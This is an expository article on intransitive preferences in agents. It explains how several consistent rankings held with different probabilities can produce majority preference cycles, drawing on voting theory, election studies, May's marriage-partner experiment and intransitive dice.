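# Intransitive preferences in AI agents: how a probability distribution over rankings produces a cycle

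## Preferences, rankings and cycles

An agent has intransitive preferences when it prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. The most troublesome case is a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists have usually attributed such cycles to confusion or error. But if an agent holds several consistent rankings of the same options, each with some probability, and prefers whichever of two options is more likely to rank higher, its preferences can form a cycle even though none of the rankings contains one. This is an old result from voting theory, applied to a single agent.

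Intransitivity matters for AI agents because many arguments about them assume that an agent has one consistent ranking of its options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) finds the same assumption in most studies of language models, which treat conflicts between a model's choices as noise around a single ranking.

### Preference, indifference and completeness

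The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparison of one thing with another by an agent, which may be a person or a group. How much of a mind this requires is disputed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, but a behavioural definition is the cautious one for machines, and Chawla and colleagues adopt it. When they write of a language model's preferences, they mean that its choices look as if they came from certain orderings, and they make no claim about the mechanism inside.

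An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A≻B, when it rates A as better than B. It is indifferent between them when it rates them as equally good. An agent that strictly prefers A to B does not also strictly prefer B to A, and is not indifferent between them. If an agent either strictly prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, then A is "at least as good as" B for that agent.

An agent's preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the agent either strictly prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view about a pair is different from being indifferent. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. If she were indifferent, sparing a single block of the pyramids would be enough to make her choose their destruction, and it probably would not be. Other gaps in an agent's preferences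 don't prevent it from choosing. A person who prefers A to each of four other objects can choose among the five without deciding how the other four compare.

Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. When it holds, strict preference and indifference are also transitive. From here on, "ranking" means a complete and transitive ordering without ties. Three options have six possible rankings, including A≻B≻C, which puts A first and C last.

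### Intransitive preferences with and without a cycle

A person might prefer A to B and B to C but never have formed a view on A against C. Her preferences are intransitive, because transitivity requires her to prefer A to C. They contain no cycle, though, and she can still choose A, since she prefers neither B nor C to it. She only needs to add a preference for A over C to make her preferences transitive.

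A classic puzzle about coffee makes a similar point with complete preferences. Line up 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. A person who likes her coffee unsweetened cannot taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive. Her strict preferences, on the other hand, all point towards less sugar and never lead back to where they began. (Some philosophers call this case cyclic as well, because a chain of indifferences closes the circle. Here a cycle means a circle in which every step is a strict preference.)

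Now suppose that the first person does compare A with C, and prefers C. Whichever of the three options she takes, she prefers one of the others, so no option is best. Adding preferences will not help her, and she has to give up one of the preferences she has.

If a finite list has no best option, meaning one to which the agent prefers no other, then the agent's preferences contain a cycle. An agent that starts at any option and keeps moving to one it prefers will either stop at a best option or return to an option it has already visited. If it returns, the steps between the two visits form a cycle. A cycle can also exist when there is a best option. If the agent prefers a fourth option D to each of A, B and C, then D is best, and the cycle among the other three matters only if D becomes unavailable.

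Schumm's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how a person might arrive at a cycle. Three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. The buyer finds boxes 1 and 2 equally attractive except that box 1 has the nicer red ball. Boxes 2 and 3 differ only in that box 2 has the nicer green ball, and boxes 3 and 1 only in that box 3 has the nicer blue one. So she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. However, her preferences within each colour are already intransitive. She finds the red ball in box 3 equal to those in boxes 1 and 2, yet prefers the one in box 1 to the one in box 2. This is a smaller version of the coffee puzzle. A cycle that comes from several rankings can arise even when each ranking is transitive, so it is harder to dismiss as a failure to tell things apart.

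Economists in particular have long regarded transitivity as a requirement of rationality. The best-known argument for it is the money pump, a series of trades that would drain money from an agent with cyclic preferences. In 1976 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could not make sense of "preferred to" if it were not transitive, just as we could not make sense of a measure of length on which "longer than" was not transitive. A third argument is that preferences should guide choice, and a cycle through A, B and C guides no choice among the three. This is a good argument against cycles, but it does not establish transitivity, because the coffee drinker and the person who never compared A with C both violate transitivity and still have an option to which they prefer nothing.

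### Why a cycle has no utility function

A utility function gives each option a number. The preferred option in any pair gets the higher number, and options the agent is indifferent between get equal numbers. If there are finitely many options and the preference is complete and transitive, such a function exists. One such function sets u(X) to the number of options, including X itself, that are no better than X.

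Suppose the agent strictly prefers A to B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's count includes everything in B's count. A's count also includes A itself, which B's count does not, because B is not at least as good as A. Hence u(A) > u(B). If the agent is indifferent between A and B, the transitivity argument applies in both directions, so u(A) = u(B). By completeness, every pair falls under one of these cases, so the order of the counts always matches the agent's preferences. For the ranking A≻B≻C, the counts are 3, 2 and 1.

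Only the order of the numbers matters. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking equally well, and the larger gap at the top does not measure how strongly the agent prefers A.

The construction can fail when there are infinitely many options. The economist Gérard Debreu's 1954 counterexample, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, concerns bundles of two goods. The agent prefers whichever bundle contains more of the first good, and compares amounts of the second only when the amounts of the first are equal. This preference is complete and transitive. But if the quantities vary continuously, every quantity of the first good needs a separate stretch of the number line, and the line does not have room for that many.

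No utility function can represent a preference cycle, even one with only three options. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

The other intransitive preferences described above do not satisfy the full definition either, but numbers can still represent much of their structure. For the person who never compared A with C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 match every preference she has, but they also order A and C, where she has no view. For the coffee drinker, one can add a threshold, so that she prefers one cup to another only when the difference in sugar is large enough to taste. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that for finitely many options, a representation by numbers and thresholds, where the threshold may differ from pair to pair, exists exactly when the strict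 preferences contain no cycle. Adding thresholds therefore makes it possible to represent many intransitive preferences, but not cyclic ones.

### Several rankings at once

So far each agent has had one preference relation, consistent or not. A distribution over rankings assigns a probability to each possible ranking of the same options, and the probabilities sum to one. With two options, A and B, there are only two rankings. For example, a distribution could assign probability 0.7 to A≻B and 0.3 to B≻A.

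The pairwise probability P(A≻B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. With two options, only one ranking does so, and P(A≻B) is that ranking's probability, 0.7. Because rankings have no ties, P(A≻B) and P(B≻A) sum to one.

There is a majority preference for A over B when P(A≻B) exceeds one half, as it does in the example. When P(A≻B) is exactly one half, there is no majority preference between the two options.

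This relation ignores how far a pairwise probability is above one half, so 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same preference. Like a strict preference, it runs in only one direction, because P(A≻B) and P(B≻A) cannot both exceed one half. It also yields a strict preference on every pair, except for exact ties, so missing comparisons are not a source of problems. Problems can arise only with three or more options, when the preferences on different pairs may not fit together.

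These definitions don't specify what the 0.7 measures. In an election, it is a share of the voters. If 70 out of 100 voters rank A above B, a ballot drawn at random places A above B with probability 0.7, and "majority preference" has its ordinary meaning of what most voters prefer.

### From electorates to a single person

The difficulty first came to light in elections. According to McLean and London's *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting* (1992), Jean-Charles de Borda told the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770 that the usual method of voting, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, could elect someone whom more than half of the voters thought the worst. He proposed giving candidates points according to their place on each ballot. The Marquis de Condorcet in effect replied with his 1785 *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions. He found that Borda's points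 could fail to elect a candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way vote. He also found that such a candidate may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter has a consistent ranking.

Condorcet's work had been forgotten by about 1820. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, had to rediscover the results himself, and in 1876 he introduced the word "cycle" for the circular case. Dodgson's work was also neglected, and the theory of voting became an established subject only in the 1950s, with the books of Kenneth Arrow and Duncan Black.

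Comparing candidates two at a time goes back at least to Ramon Llull (about 1232 to 1316), a Majorcan theologian and missionary, some five centuries before Condorcet. Llull wrote three texts on church elections, which Hägele and Pukelsheim edited and translated in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems* (2001). In what they take to be the earliest, from before 1283, the electors compare 16 candidates in all 120 possible pairs. The winner of each comparison receives one point, and the candidate with the most points wins the office. Hägele and Pukelsheim estimate that such an election would have lasted 10 to 20 hours. Perhaps for that reason, Llull proposed a shorter method in 1299, in which the loser of each comparison drops out and 15 comparisons are enough.

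The historical evidence suggests that Llull did not discover that majorities can violate transitivity, although some writers, including Chawla and colleagues, credit him with it. In *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, McLean, Lorrey and Colomer infer this from his change of method. His early method could have exposed a cycle, but his method of 1299 could not, because it skips most of the comparisons. Llull's view of elections fits their reading. He believed that God knew who was worthiest and that honest electors would find the same answer, so he would have had little reason to look for a cycle. Hägele and Pukelsheim give an example of three electors whose majorities form a cycle under Llull's exhaustive method, but the example is modern.

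The American mathematician Kenneth May extended the idea from electorates to individuals. In 1952 he had given the first mathematical account of what distinguishes majority rule from other ways of deciding between two options. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's actual preferences, even approximately. Utility requires transitivity, and May cited experimental evidence that people's preferences are sometimes circular. He proposed that a person who judges options by several criteria is much like a committee. Each criterion may rank the options consistently, but someone who follows the majority of the criteria can still end up with circular preferences.

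## How three consistent rankings produce a cycle

Three criteria are enough to give May's committee-like person cyclic preferences. Suppose that she weighs the criteria equally and that her options rank A≻B≻C on the first, B≻C≻A on the second and C≻A≻B on the third. Each ranking then has probability 1/3. The table shows which rankings agree with each step of the cycle.

| Ranking | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
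|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 1/3 | yes | yes | no |
| B≻C≻A | 1/3 | no | yes | yes |
| C≻A≻B | 1/3 | yes | no | yes |
| Pairwise probability | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Her majority preferences are A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. A different pair of rankings supports each preference. A≻B≻C and C≻A≻B put A over B, A≻B≻C and B≻C≻A put B over C, and B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B put C over A. Each ranking supports two of the majority preferences and contradicts the third.

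Most of the probability can favour A over B, and most of it B over C, without most of it favouring A over C. Only the rankings that belong to both majorities have to place A above C, and two majorities of 2/3 can share as little as 1/3. In this example they share only A≻B≻C, and the other two rankings both place C above A. In general, majorities of p and q share at least p + q − 1, so most of the probability must favour A over C if p + q is greater than 3/2, for instance if both p and q exceed 3/4.

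The three rankings are rotations of one another. Moving the first option of A≻B≻C to the end gives B≻C≻A, and doing the same again gives C≻A≻B. This makes the equal-weights example perfectly symmetrical, and one might suspect that the cycle is only a three-way tie in disguise. Unequal weights can produce a cycle too, however. If the same rankings have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, then:

- P(A≻B) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65
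- P(B≻C) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75
- P(C≻A) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60

In this 40/35/25 example, the most probable ranking puts A first and C last, yet the majority preference is for C over A. Only one ranking reverses each pairwise preference in the cycle, so the probability of that preference is one minus that ranking's weight. If no other rankings have any weight, the cycle exists exactly when all three weights are below one half, so small changes to the weights in this example leave it intact. Raising the weight of A≻B≻C from 0.40 to 0.50 would leave C and A tied, which would break the cycle.

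### The limit of two thirds

Any ranking of three options agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". It can't agree with all three, because they form a circle, or with none, because it would then place B over A, A over C and C over B, a circle in the other direction. The three rankings in the examples agree with two statements each, and their reverses, C≻B≻A, A≻C≻B and B≻A≻C, agree with one each.

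Every ranking of A, B and C agrees with one or two of the statements A≻B, B≻C and C≻A. The sum P(A≻B) + P(B≻C) + P(C≻A) is the average number that a ranking drawn from the distribution agrees with, so it lies between 1 and 2. The three probabilities therefore cannot all exceed 2/3. They can all equal 2/3 only in the equal-weights example. A sum of 2 leaves no weight for the reverse rankings, and each of the other three disagrees with a different statement, so each must have weight 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The upper bound of 2, called the triangle inequality, can also be used to test whether observed choices could come from a distribution over rankings.

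A cycle occurs only if all three probabilities exceed 1/2, so their sum must exceed 3/2. That sum equals 1 plus the combined probability of the three rotations, so the combined probability must exceed 1/2.

The limit suggests a simple safeguard, which MacIver (2017) describes for elections in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* If A counts as preferred to B only with a two-thirds supermajority, three options cannot form a cycle. The majority must be more than two thirds, because the equal-weights example produces a cycle at exactly two thirds. The drawback is that many pairs will have no preference, including two of the three pairs in the 40/35/25 example.

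### The exact condition for three options

Pairing each ranking with its reverse simplifies the problem when all six rankings have some probability. The two disagree about every pair of options, so equal amounts of probability on them cancel out, leaving the probability of the ranking minus the probability of its reverse. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002) call this difference the net preference probability in *A general concept of majority rule*. "Net weight" is a shorter name for it.

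Let x be the net weight of A≻B≻C, y that of B≻C≻A and z that of C≻A≻B. The first and third rankings place A above B, the second places B above A, and the reverses do the opposite. The same reasoning for the other two pairs gives:

- P(A≻B) − P(B≻A) = x + z − y
- P(B≻C) − P(C≻B) = x + y − z
- P(C≻A) − P(A≻C) = y + z − x

The cycle A over B over C over A exists exactly when all three differences are positive, meaning that each net weight is smaller than the sum of the other two. Adding any two of the lines shows that x, y and z must then all be positive. The opposite cycle exists exactly when −x, −y and −z meet the same condition. Regenwetter and colleagues use equivalent equations for the pairwise margins in their proofs, but do not state the condition in this form.

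Here is a distribution that gives every ranking some weight:

| Ranking | Probability | Reverse | Probability | Net weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A≻B≻C | 0.30 | C≻B≻A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B≻C≻A | 0.25 | A≻C≻B | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C≻A≻B | 0.20 | B≻A≻C | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The largest net weight, 0.20, is smaller than the sum of the other two, 0.15 + 0.15, so there is a cycle. A is preferred to B with probability 0.60, B to C with probability 0.60, and C to A with probability 0.55. Moving 0.05 of probability from each of B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B to A≻B≻C changes the net weights to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. The largest is now greater than the sum of the other two. P(C≻A) falls to 0.45, and the cycle disappears. The majority preference for every pair now matches A≻B≻C, although that ranking has a probability of only 0.40.

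If a single ranking has a probability of at least one half, no cycle can exist. Every cycle contains a step that contradicts that ranking, and the rankings that agree with that step have a combined probability of at most one half, which is not a majority. This argument works for any number of options.

Three options also cannot form a cycle if one of them never comes last. The cycle A≻B≻C≻A requires the rankings A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B to all have positive net weight, and each of these puts a different option last. If C never comes last, for example, A≻B≻C has zero probability, so its net weight cannot be positive. The reverses of these rankings also each put a different option last, so the opposite cycle is impossible too. The same reasoning applies to an option that never comes first or never comes in the middle.

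These three cases make up the economist Amartya Sen's condition of value restriction. The best-known way to satisfy it is to have options on a line, such as parties from left to right, and voters who each prefer parties nearer their own position. No such voter ranks the middle one of three parties last. These preferences are called "single-peaked" because each voter's preference is highest at one point on the line and falls on either side.

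Sen's value restriction is stricter than it needs to be, since a single voter with an unusual ranking can violate it. After cancellation, it is enough that, for some option, every ranking that puts that option last is no more probable than the reverse ranking. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, describe two conditions of this kind from earlier work by Regenwetter and Grofman, "net value restriction" and "net preference majority". Together they cover every case in which majorities over rankings without ties are transitive. Either the net weights x, y and z do not all have the same sign, or one of them outweighs the other two combined. In four surveys of American voters, Regenwetter and colleagues found transitive majorities even though the voters' rankings violated Sen's condition each time.

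### More than three options

With more options, every step of a cycle can have a much larger majority. A ranking of n options has n rotations, including itself. If each rotation has probability 1/n, option 1 is above option 2 with probability (n − 1)/n, because option 2 is higher only in the rotation that begins with option 2 and ends with option 1. The same holds for each option and the next, and for the last option and option 1, so every step of the cycle has this probability. For ten options, it is 90%.

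In a cycle of n steps, the steps' probabilities cannot all exceed (n − 1)/n, because every ranking reverses at least one step. But this limit approaches 1 as n grows, so a long enough cycle can pass any threshold below unanimity. MacIver concludes that no supermajority rule prevents cycles in general.

The limit of two thirds still applies to any three of the ten options. Options 1, 4 and 7, for example, form a smaller cycle, with probabilities of 70%, 70% and 60%. If no pair is tied, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If the majority preference is for the third option in the longer cycle over the first, the first three options form a cycle. Otherwise, removing the second option leaves a cycle that is one step shorter, and the same comparison can be repeated until only three options remain. This argument can fail when there are ties. With the four rotations of four options, option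 1 ties with option 3 and option 2 with option 4, so the only cycle has four steps.

Cycles are only one of the patterns that majority preferences can form. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that if we choose a preferred option or a tie for every pair of options, some set of rankings will produce exactly those majority preferences, even if our choices are inconsistent with one another.

His construction uses two rankings for each preference of X over Y in the pattern. The first ranking begins with X and then Y, followed by all the other options. The second begins with those other options in reverse order and ends with X and then Y. The two rankings agree that X is above Y and disagree about every other pair, so they affect only the comparison of X with Y. Doing this for every preference in the pattern, and giving all the resulting rankings equal probability, produces the whole pattern.

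For the cycle A over B over C over A, the construction uses each of A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B twice, which is the same as the equal-weights example. If the pattern contains m preferences, each has a pairwise probability of 1/2 + 1/(2m). This is 2/3 for three preferences, but only about 51% for ten options with a preference on all 45 pairs. McGarvey's theorem therefore allows any pattern of majority preferences, but it doesn't guarantee that they can all be strong, because the pairwise probabilities must still obey the triangle inequality.

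### How often cycles occur

The simplest estimate of how often a cycle occurs assumes that three voters each pick one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely outcomes. A cycle arises only when the voters hold the three rankings from the equal-weights example, one each, or the reverses of those three, one each. Each set can be distributed among the voters in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216 = 1/18, or about 5.6%.

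As the number of voters grows, with each still choosing a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 8.77%. It would be 25% if the three majorities were independent coin tosses, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The actual probability is lower because each voter's ranking is consistent, so a voter who agrees with one step of the cycle is less likely to agree with the next. The correlation between any two steps is −1/3, and the standard formula for three correlated normal variables gives 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), or 0.0877.

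Voting theorists call this assumption of equally likely rankings the impartial culture. It describes a population in which every pair of options is exactly tied, so any cycle in a sample arises by chance. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved that, for three options and very large samples, no population makes a cycle more likely than the impartial culture does, unless the population itself has intransitive majorities. They conjecture the same for more options. If the population's majorities are transitive and even one pair is not tied, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as the sample grows. If the population has a cycle, a large enough sample will almost certainly reproduce it.

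How large the sample must be depends on the margins. Tsetlin and colleagues give an example in which A≻B≻C has a probability slightly above one half, and B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B split the rest equally. Suppose the probabilities are 0.502, 0.249 and 0.249. This distribution has no cycle, but a sample from it has one whenever each ranking is held by fewer than half of its voters. That happens in about 45% of samples of 1,001 voters and about 0.003% of samples of 1,000,001.

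If all distributions over the six rankings are equally likely, the probability that one produces a cycle is 1/16, or 6.25%. For an agent with a fixed distribution over rankings, this probability is more relevant than how often random samples of voters produce a cycle, although there is no reason to expect an agent's distribution to be random.

This figure can be derived from the net weights. Drawing six independent numbers from the same exponential distribution and dividing each by their total gives a uniformly random distribution over the six rankings. The division doesn't change which net weights are larger, so we can ignore it. The difference between two such numbers is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size also follows an exponential distribution.

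A cycle in either direction requires the three net weights to have the same sign, which has probability 1/4, and each to be smaller in size than the other two combined. The sizes are exponentially distributed, so one exceeds another with probability 1/2. If it does, the excess follows the same distribution and exceeds the third size with probability 1/2. Each net weight therefore exceeds the other two combined with probability 1/4. Only one can do so at a time, so the probability that none does is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The probability of a cycle is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

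Real electorates have far fewer cycles than these figures would suggest. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, drew repeated random samples from eight national election surveys in the United States, Germany and France. Cycles appeared in about 2% of three-voter samples from the 1976 German survey and about 3% of five-voter samples from the 1996 American survey. In the American survey, they had disappeared by 50 voters. Regenwetter and colleagues attribute the stability of most samples to the large margins between the candidates or parties. When the margins were small, a sample was much more likely to produce a consistent but wrong ordering than a cycle. Samples of 500 voters from the 1976 German survey almost never had a cycle, but about a third of them ordered the parties differently from the full survey.

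The largest study of actual elections is *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), which covers 253 elections in 59 countries. Barbaro and Kurella inferred each respondent's ranking from how much they liked each party or candidate on an 11-point scale. In all 212 parliamentary elections, one party would have beaten every other in a two-way vote. The same was true of one candidate in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's in 2011, and that cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Cycles can also occur below the winner, so they checked every set of three parties or candidates as well, and found cycles in five of 8,099 sets, or 0.06%.

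Barbaro and Kurella attribute this mainly to ideology. Respondents tended to like parties less the further they were from their own position on a left–right scale, and they seldom ranked the middle one of three parties last, so their rankings come close to meeting the never-last condition. The condition doesn't have to hold perfectly for cycles to be rare. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) reports that Richard Niemi found in simulations that transitive majorities become more likely as the share of single-peaked rankings rises. Cycles are therefore rare in elections because of how voters see parties, and this rarity carries over to a single agent only if the agent's rankings have a similar common structure.

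The Dutch election of 2017 shows how much protection such a structure gives against a cycle, even when the margins are tiny. Of 938 respondents, 342 preferred the centrist party D66 to the conservative VVD, and 327 preferred the VVD. The VVD led the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 also led GroenLinks. Reversing both of the leads that involve the VVD would have created a cycle, but only the 50 respondents who ranked the parties GroenLinks≻VVD≻D66 count towards both reversals. A random sample with more supporters of GroenLinks will usually also have more voters who prefer D66 to the VVD, which makes GroenLinks more likely to beat the VVD but the VVD less likely to beat D66.

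## How one agent can hold several rankings and choose between options

In an election, the probability of a ranking is the share of voters who hold it. For a single agent, the probability has to measure something else, such as the agent's confidence in the ranking or how often the ranking governs its choices. Majorities are calculated the same way in every case, but the way the agent uses its rankings to choose varies. An agent whose majority preferences form a cycle does not always make cyclic choices.

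### What the probabilities can stand for

An agent may be unsure which values are right. Suppose a health official has to choose between three programmes. A would save the most lives, B would do the most for the worst-off patients, and C would leave patients the most freedom. She believes that one of these aims is right but does not know which. If it is saving lives, the ranking is A≻B≻C; if it is helping the worst off, B≻C≻A; and if it is freedom, C≻A≻B. She is 40% confident that the right aim is saving lives, 35% that it is helping the worst off, and 25% that it is freedom.

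This is the 40/35/25 example, so she is 65% sure that A is better than B, 75% sure that B is better than C, and 60% sure that C is better than A. These beliefs are consistent, and the cycle appears only when she prefers whichever programme in each pair is more likely to be better.

*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes a similar case, in which a novice wants to buy a computer and knows only what several consumer guides recommend. Following the majority of the guides is reasonable, but it can lead to the same kind of cycle.

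The rankings can also belong to parts of an agent that have different aims. A person deciding how to spend the evening might want rest, company and progress at work. For rest, she ranks home above a party and the party above the office. For company, she ranks the party first, then the office, where she has colleagues, then home. For progress at work, she ranks the office first, then home, then the party, which would leave her tired the next day. The probability of each ranking is how much its aim influences her choices. Unlike the official, she is not looking for the one correct ranking, so learning more about the options may not settle the conflict.

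The line between one agent with several parts and a group is not sharp. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine a benevolent dictator who wants to impose the programme his subjects would have chosen for themselves. He chooses alone, but any reason his subjects would have had for following the majority also applies to him. In their opposite case, a panel of doctors chooses a treatment for one patient. The doctors are a group, but they serve one person's interests, so Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that their choices should perhaps meet the standards for an individual.

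### May's marriage partners

Options with several attributes give an agent one ranking per attribute. May tested this case by asking 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report the descriptions that he gave:

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
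| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The candidates rank A≻B≻C by intelligence, B≻C≻A by looks and C≻A≻B by wealth. If the three attributes count equally, this is the equal-weights example.

Seventeen students made cyclic choices. That number alone is weak evidence, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, and students who tossed a coin for each pair would have produced about 15 or 16. But all 17 students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as the majority of the attributes did. Random cycles are equally likely to go in either direction, so the chance that all 17 would match the majority is 1 in 131,072. May concluded that these students were using majority rule.

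The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, including 21 who ranked them from most to least intelligent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that such students either treated one attribute as decisive or weighed a large advantage on one attribute against a small disadvantage on another. They add that people are more inclined to make such trade-offs once they notice their choices form a cycle. May's experiment was also informal, and the choices were hypothetical.

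A later study, *Transitive mate preferences* by Wang, He and He, gives less support to cycles. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. Wang, He and He fitted four models with transitive preferences and four that allow intransitive ones, and they report in their preprint that all the transitive models explained the choices better. May, however, had constructed his candidates so that their attributes conflicted in exactly the way that produces a cycle, and most sets of potential partners will not have attributes that conflict in this way.

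The same pattern can arise wherever criteria conflict. Nurmi's *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* gives the example of three universities ranked on publications, teaching and outside influence, where each criterion gives a different rotation of the same order. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that twelve options can form a cycle even if the agent prefers one option to another only when it ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve attributes.

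When an agent has more than one kind of ranking, the probabilities depend on which kind it counts. Nurmi describes someone choosing between two applicants for a professorship, A and B, with the help of three advisers. Each adviser says which applicant is better at research, at teaching and at attracting funds.

| | Research | Teaching | Funding | Better on most merits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | A | B | A | A |
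| Adviser 2 | A | A | B | A |
| Adviser 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Favoured by most advisers | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, so counting advisers gives P(A≻B) = 2/3. But most advisers favour B on two of the three merits, so counting merits gives P(A≻B) = 1/3. This disagreement, known as Ostrogorski's paradox, needs only two options and contains no cycle, but it means that an agent's majority preference is not well defined until we specify what each ranking represents, such as an adviser or a merit.

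### Preferences that vary over time

An agent's ranking may change from one occasion to the next. A listener might rank jazz, folk and opera differently when she is tired, cheerful or sad. The probability of each ranking is the share of occasions on which she holds it. Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, note that people's choices between the same two options often fluctuate dramatically, even over very short periods.

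Researchers often assume that the option a person chooses most frequently is the one she truly prefers. Regenwetter and Popova warn that the most frequent choices can form a cycle, which is Condorcet's paradox. If the listener holds a different one of the rankings in the equal-weights example in each of three sessions, her choices are consistent within each session, but her most frequent choices across all three form a cycle. *Testing Transitivity* likewise notes that changes between sessions can look like violations of transitivity even when the person's preferences are transitive at each moment.

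### Portfolios that beat each other in a circle

An agent that does not know what its options will bring has a ranking for each way that things might turn out. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, discuss an example by Butler and Blavatskyy in which a broker receives a reward for picking the portfolio that earns the most over the coming year. Portfolio A pays $4m with probability 2/3 and $1m otherwise. B pays $3m for certain. C pays $5m with probability 1/3 and $2m otherwise. The payoffs of A and C are independent, so there are four possible states of the world:

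| A pays | B pays | C pays | Probability | Ranking by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $3m | $2m | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | A≻B≻C |
| $4m | $3m | $5m | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | C≻A≻B |
| $1m | $3m | $2m | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | B≻C≻A |
| $1m | $3m | $5m | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | C≻B≻A |

A pays more than B with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and B pays more than C with the same probability. C pays more than A in every state except the one at the top of the table, so with probability 5/9. A broker who prefers whichever portfolio is more likely to pay more therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

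All three portfolios have an expected payoff of $3m, so someone who cares only about expected money is indifferent between them. The cycle depends on ignoring how much more one portfolio pays than another. For example, B usually beats C, but only by $1m, whereas C beats B by $2m when it wins. The size of the gap doesn't matter to a broker rewarded only for coming out ahead, but it would matter to most investors. Bar-Hillel and Margalit similarly remark that people would rather eat a delicious pie that is not the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

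### The Steinhaus–Trybula paradox

The portfolios illustrate a discovery from 1959. According to *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2013), Steinhaus and Trybuła showed in a note that year that three independent random quantities can form a cycle in which each is more likely than not to exceed the next. They had in mind the strength of steel bars from three batches. A bar from batch A may usually be stronger than one from B, a bar from B stronger than one from C, and a bar from C stronger than one from A.

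The paradox became popular in the form of dice after 1970, when the mathematics writer Martin Gardner presented a set of four designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Die A has the faces 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, die B has 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, die C has 2, 2, 2, 2, 6 and 6, and every face of die D is a 3. B beats A, C beats B, D beats C and A beats D, each with probability 2/3.

With only three independent quantities, the three probabilities cannot all be as high as 2/3. Changing the odds of the portfolios shows why. Let p be the probability that A pays $4m, and also the probability that C pays $2m. Then A beats B with probability p, and B beats C with probability p. C beats A unless A pays $4m and C pays $2m. Because the payoffs are independent, that combination has probability p², so C beats A with probability 1 − p². Raising p strengthens the first two steps of the cycle and weakens the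 last. All three are equal when

p = 1 − p²,

whose positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

No three independent quantities can give all three steps of the cycle a probability above 0.618. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, state a condition that Trybuła proved. If x, y and z are the probabilities of the three steps and no two quantities are ever equal, at least one of x + yz, y + zx and z + xy is at most 1. But if all three probabilities were above 0.618, each sum would be greater than 0.618 + 0.618², which is 1.

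This obstacle disappears if the payoffs are dependent. Suppose that each portfolio keeps its original odds, but C pays $5m only in years when A pays $4m. There are then three equally likely states: A pays $4m and C pays $5m (C≻A≻B), A pays $4m and C pays $2m (A≻B≻C), or A pays $1m and C pays $2m (B≻C≻A). This is the equal-weights example, so each step of the cycle has probability 2/3. When the payoffs are independent, A sometimes pays $1m in a year when C pays $5m. The ranking in that case, C≻B≻A, agrees with only one step of the cycle and so lowers the average.

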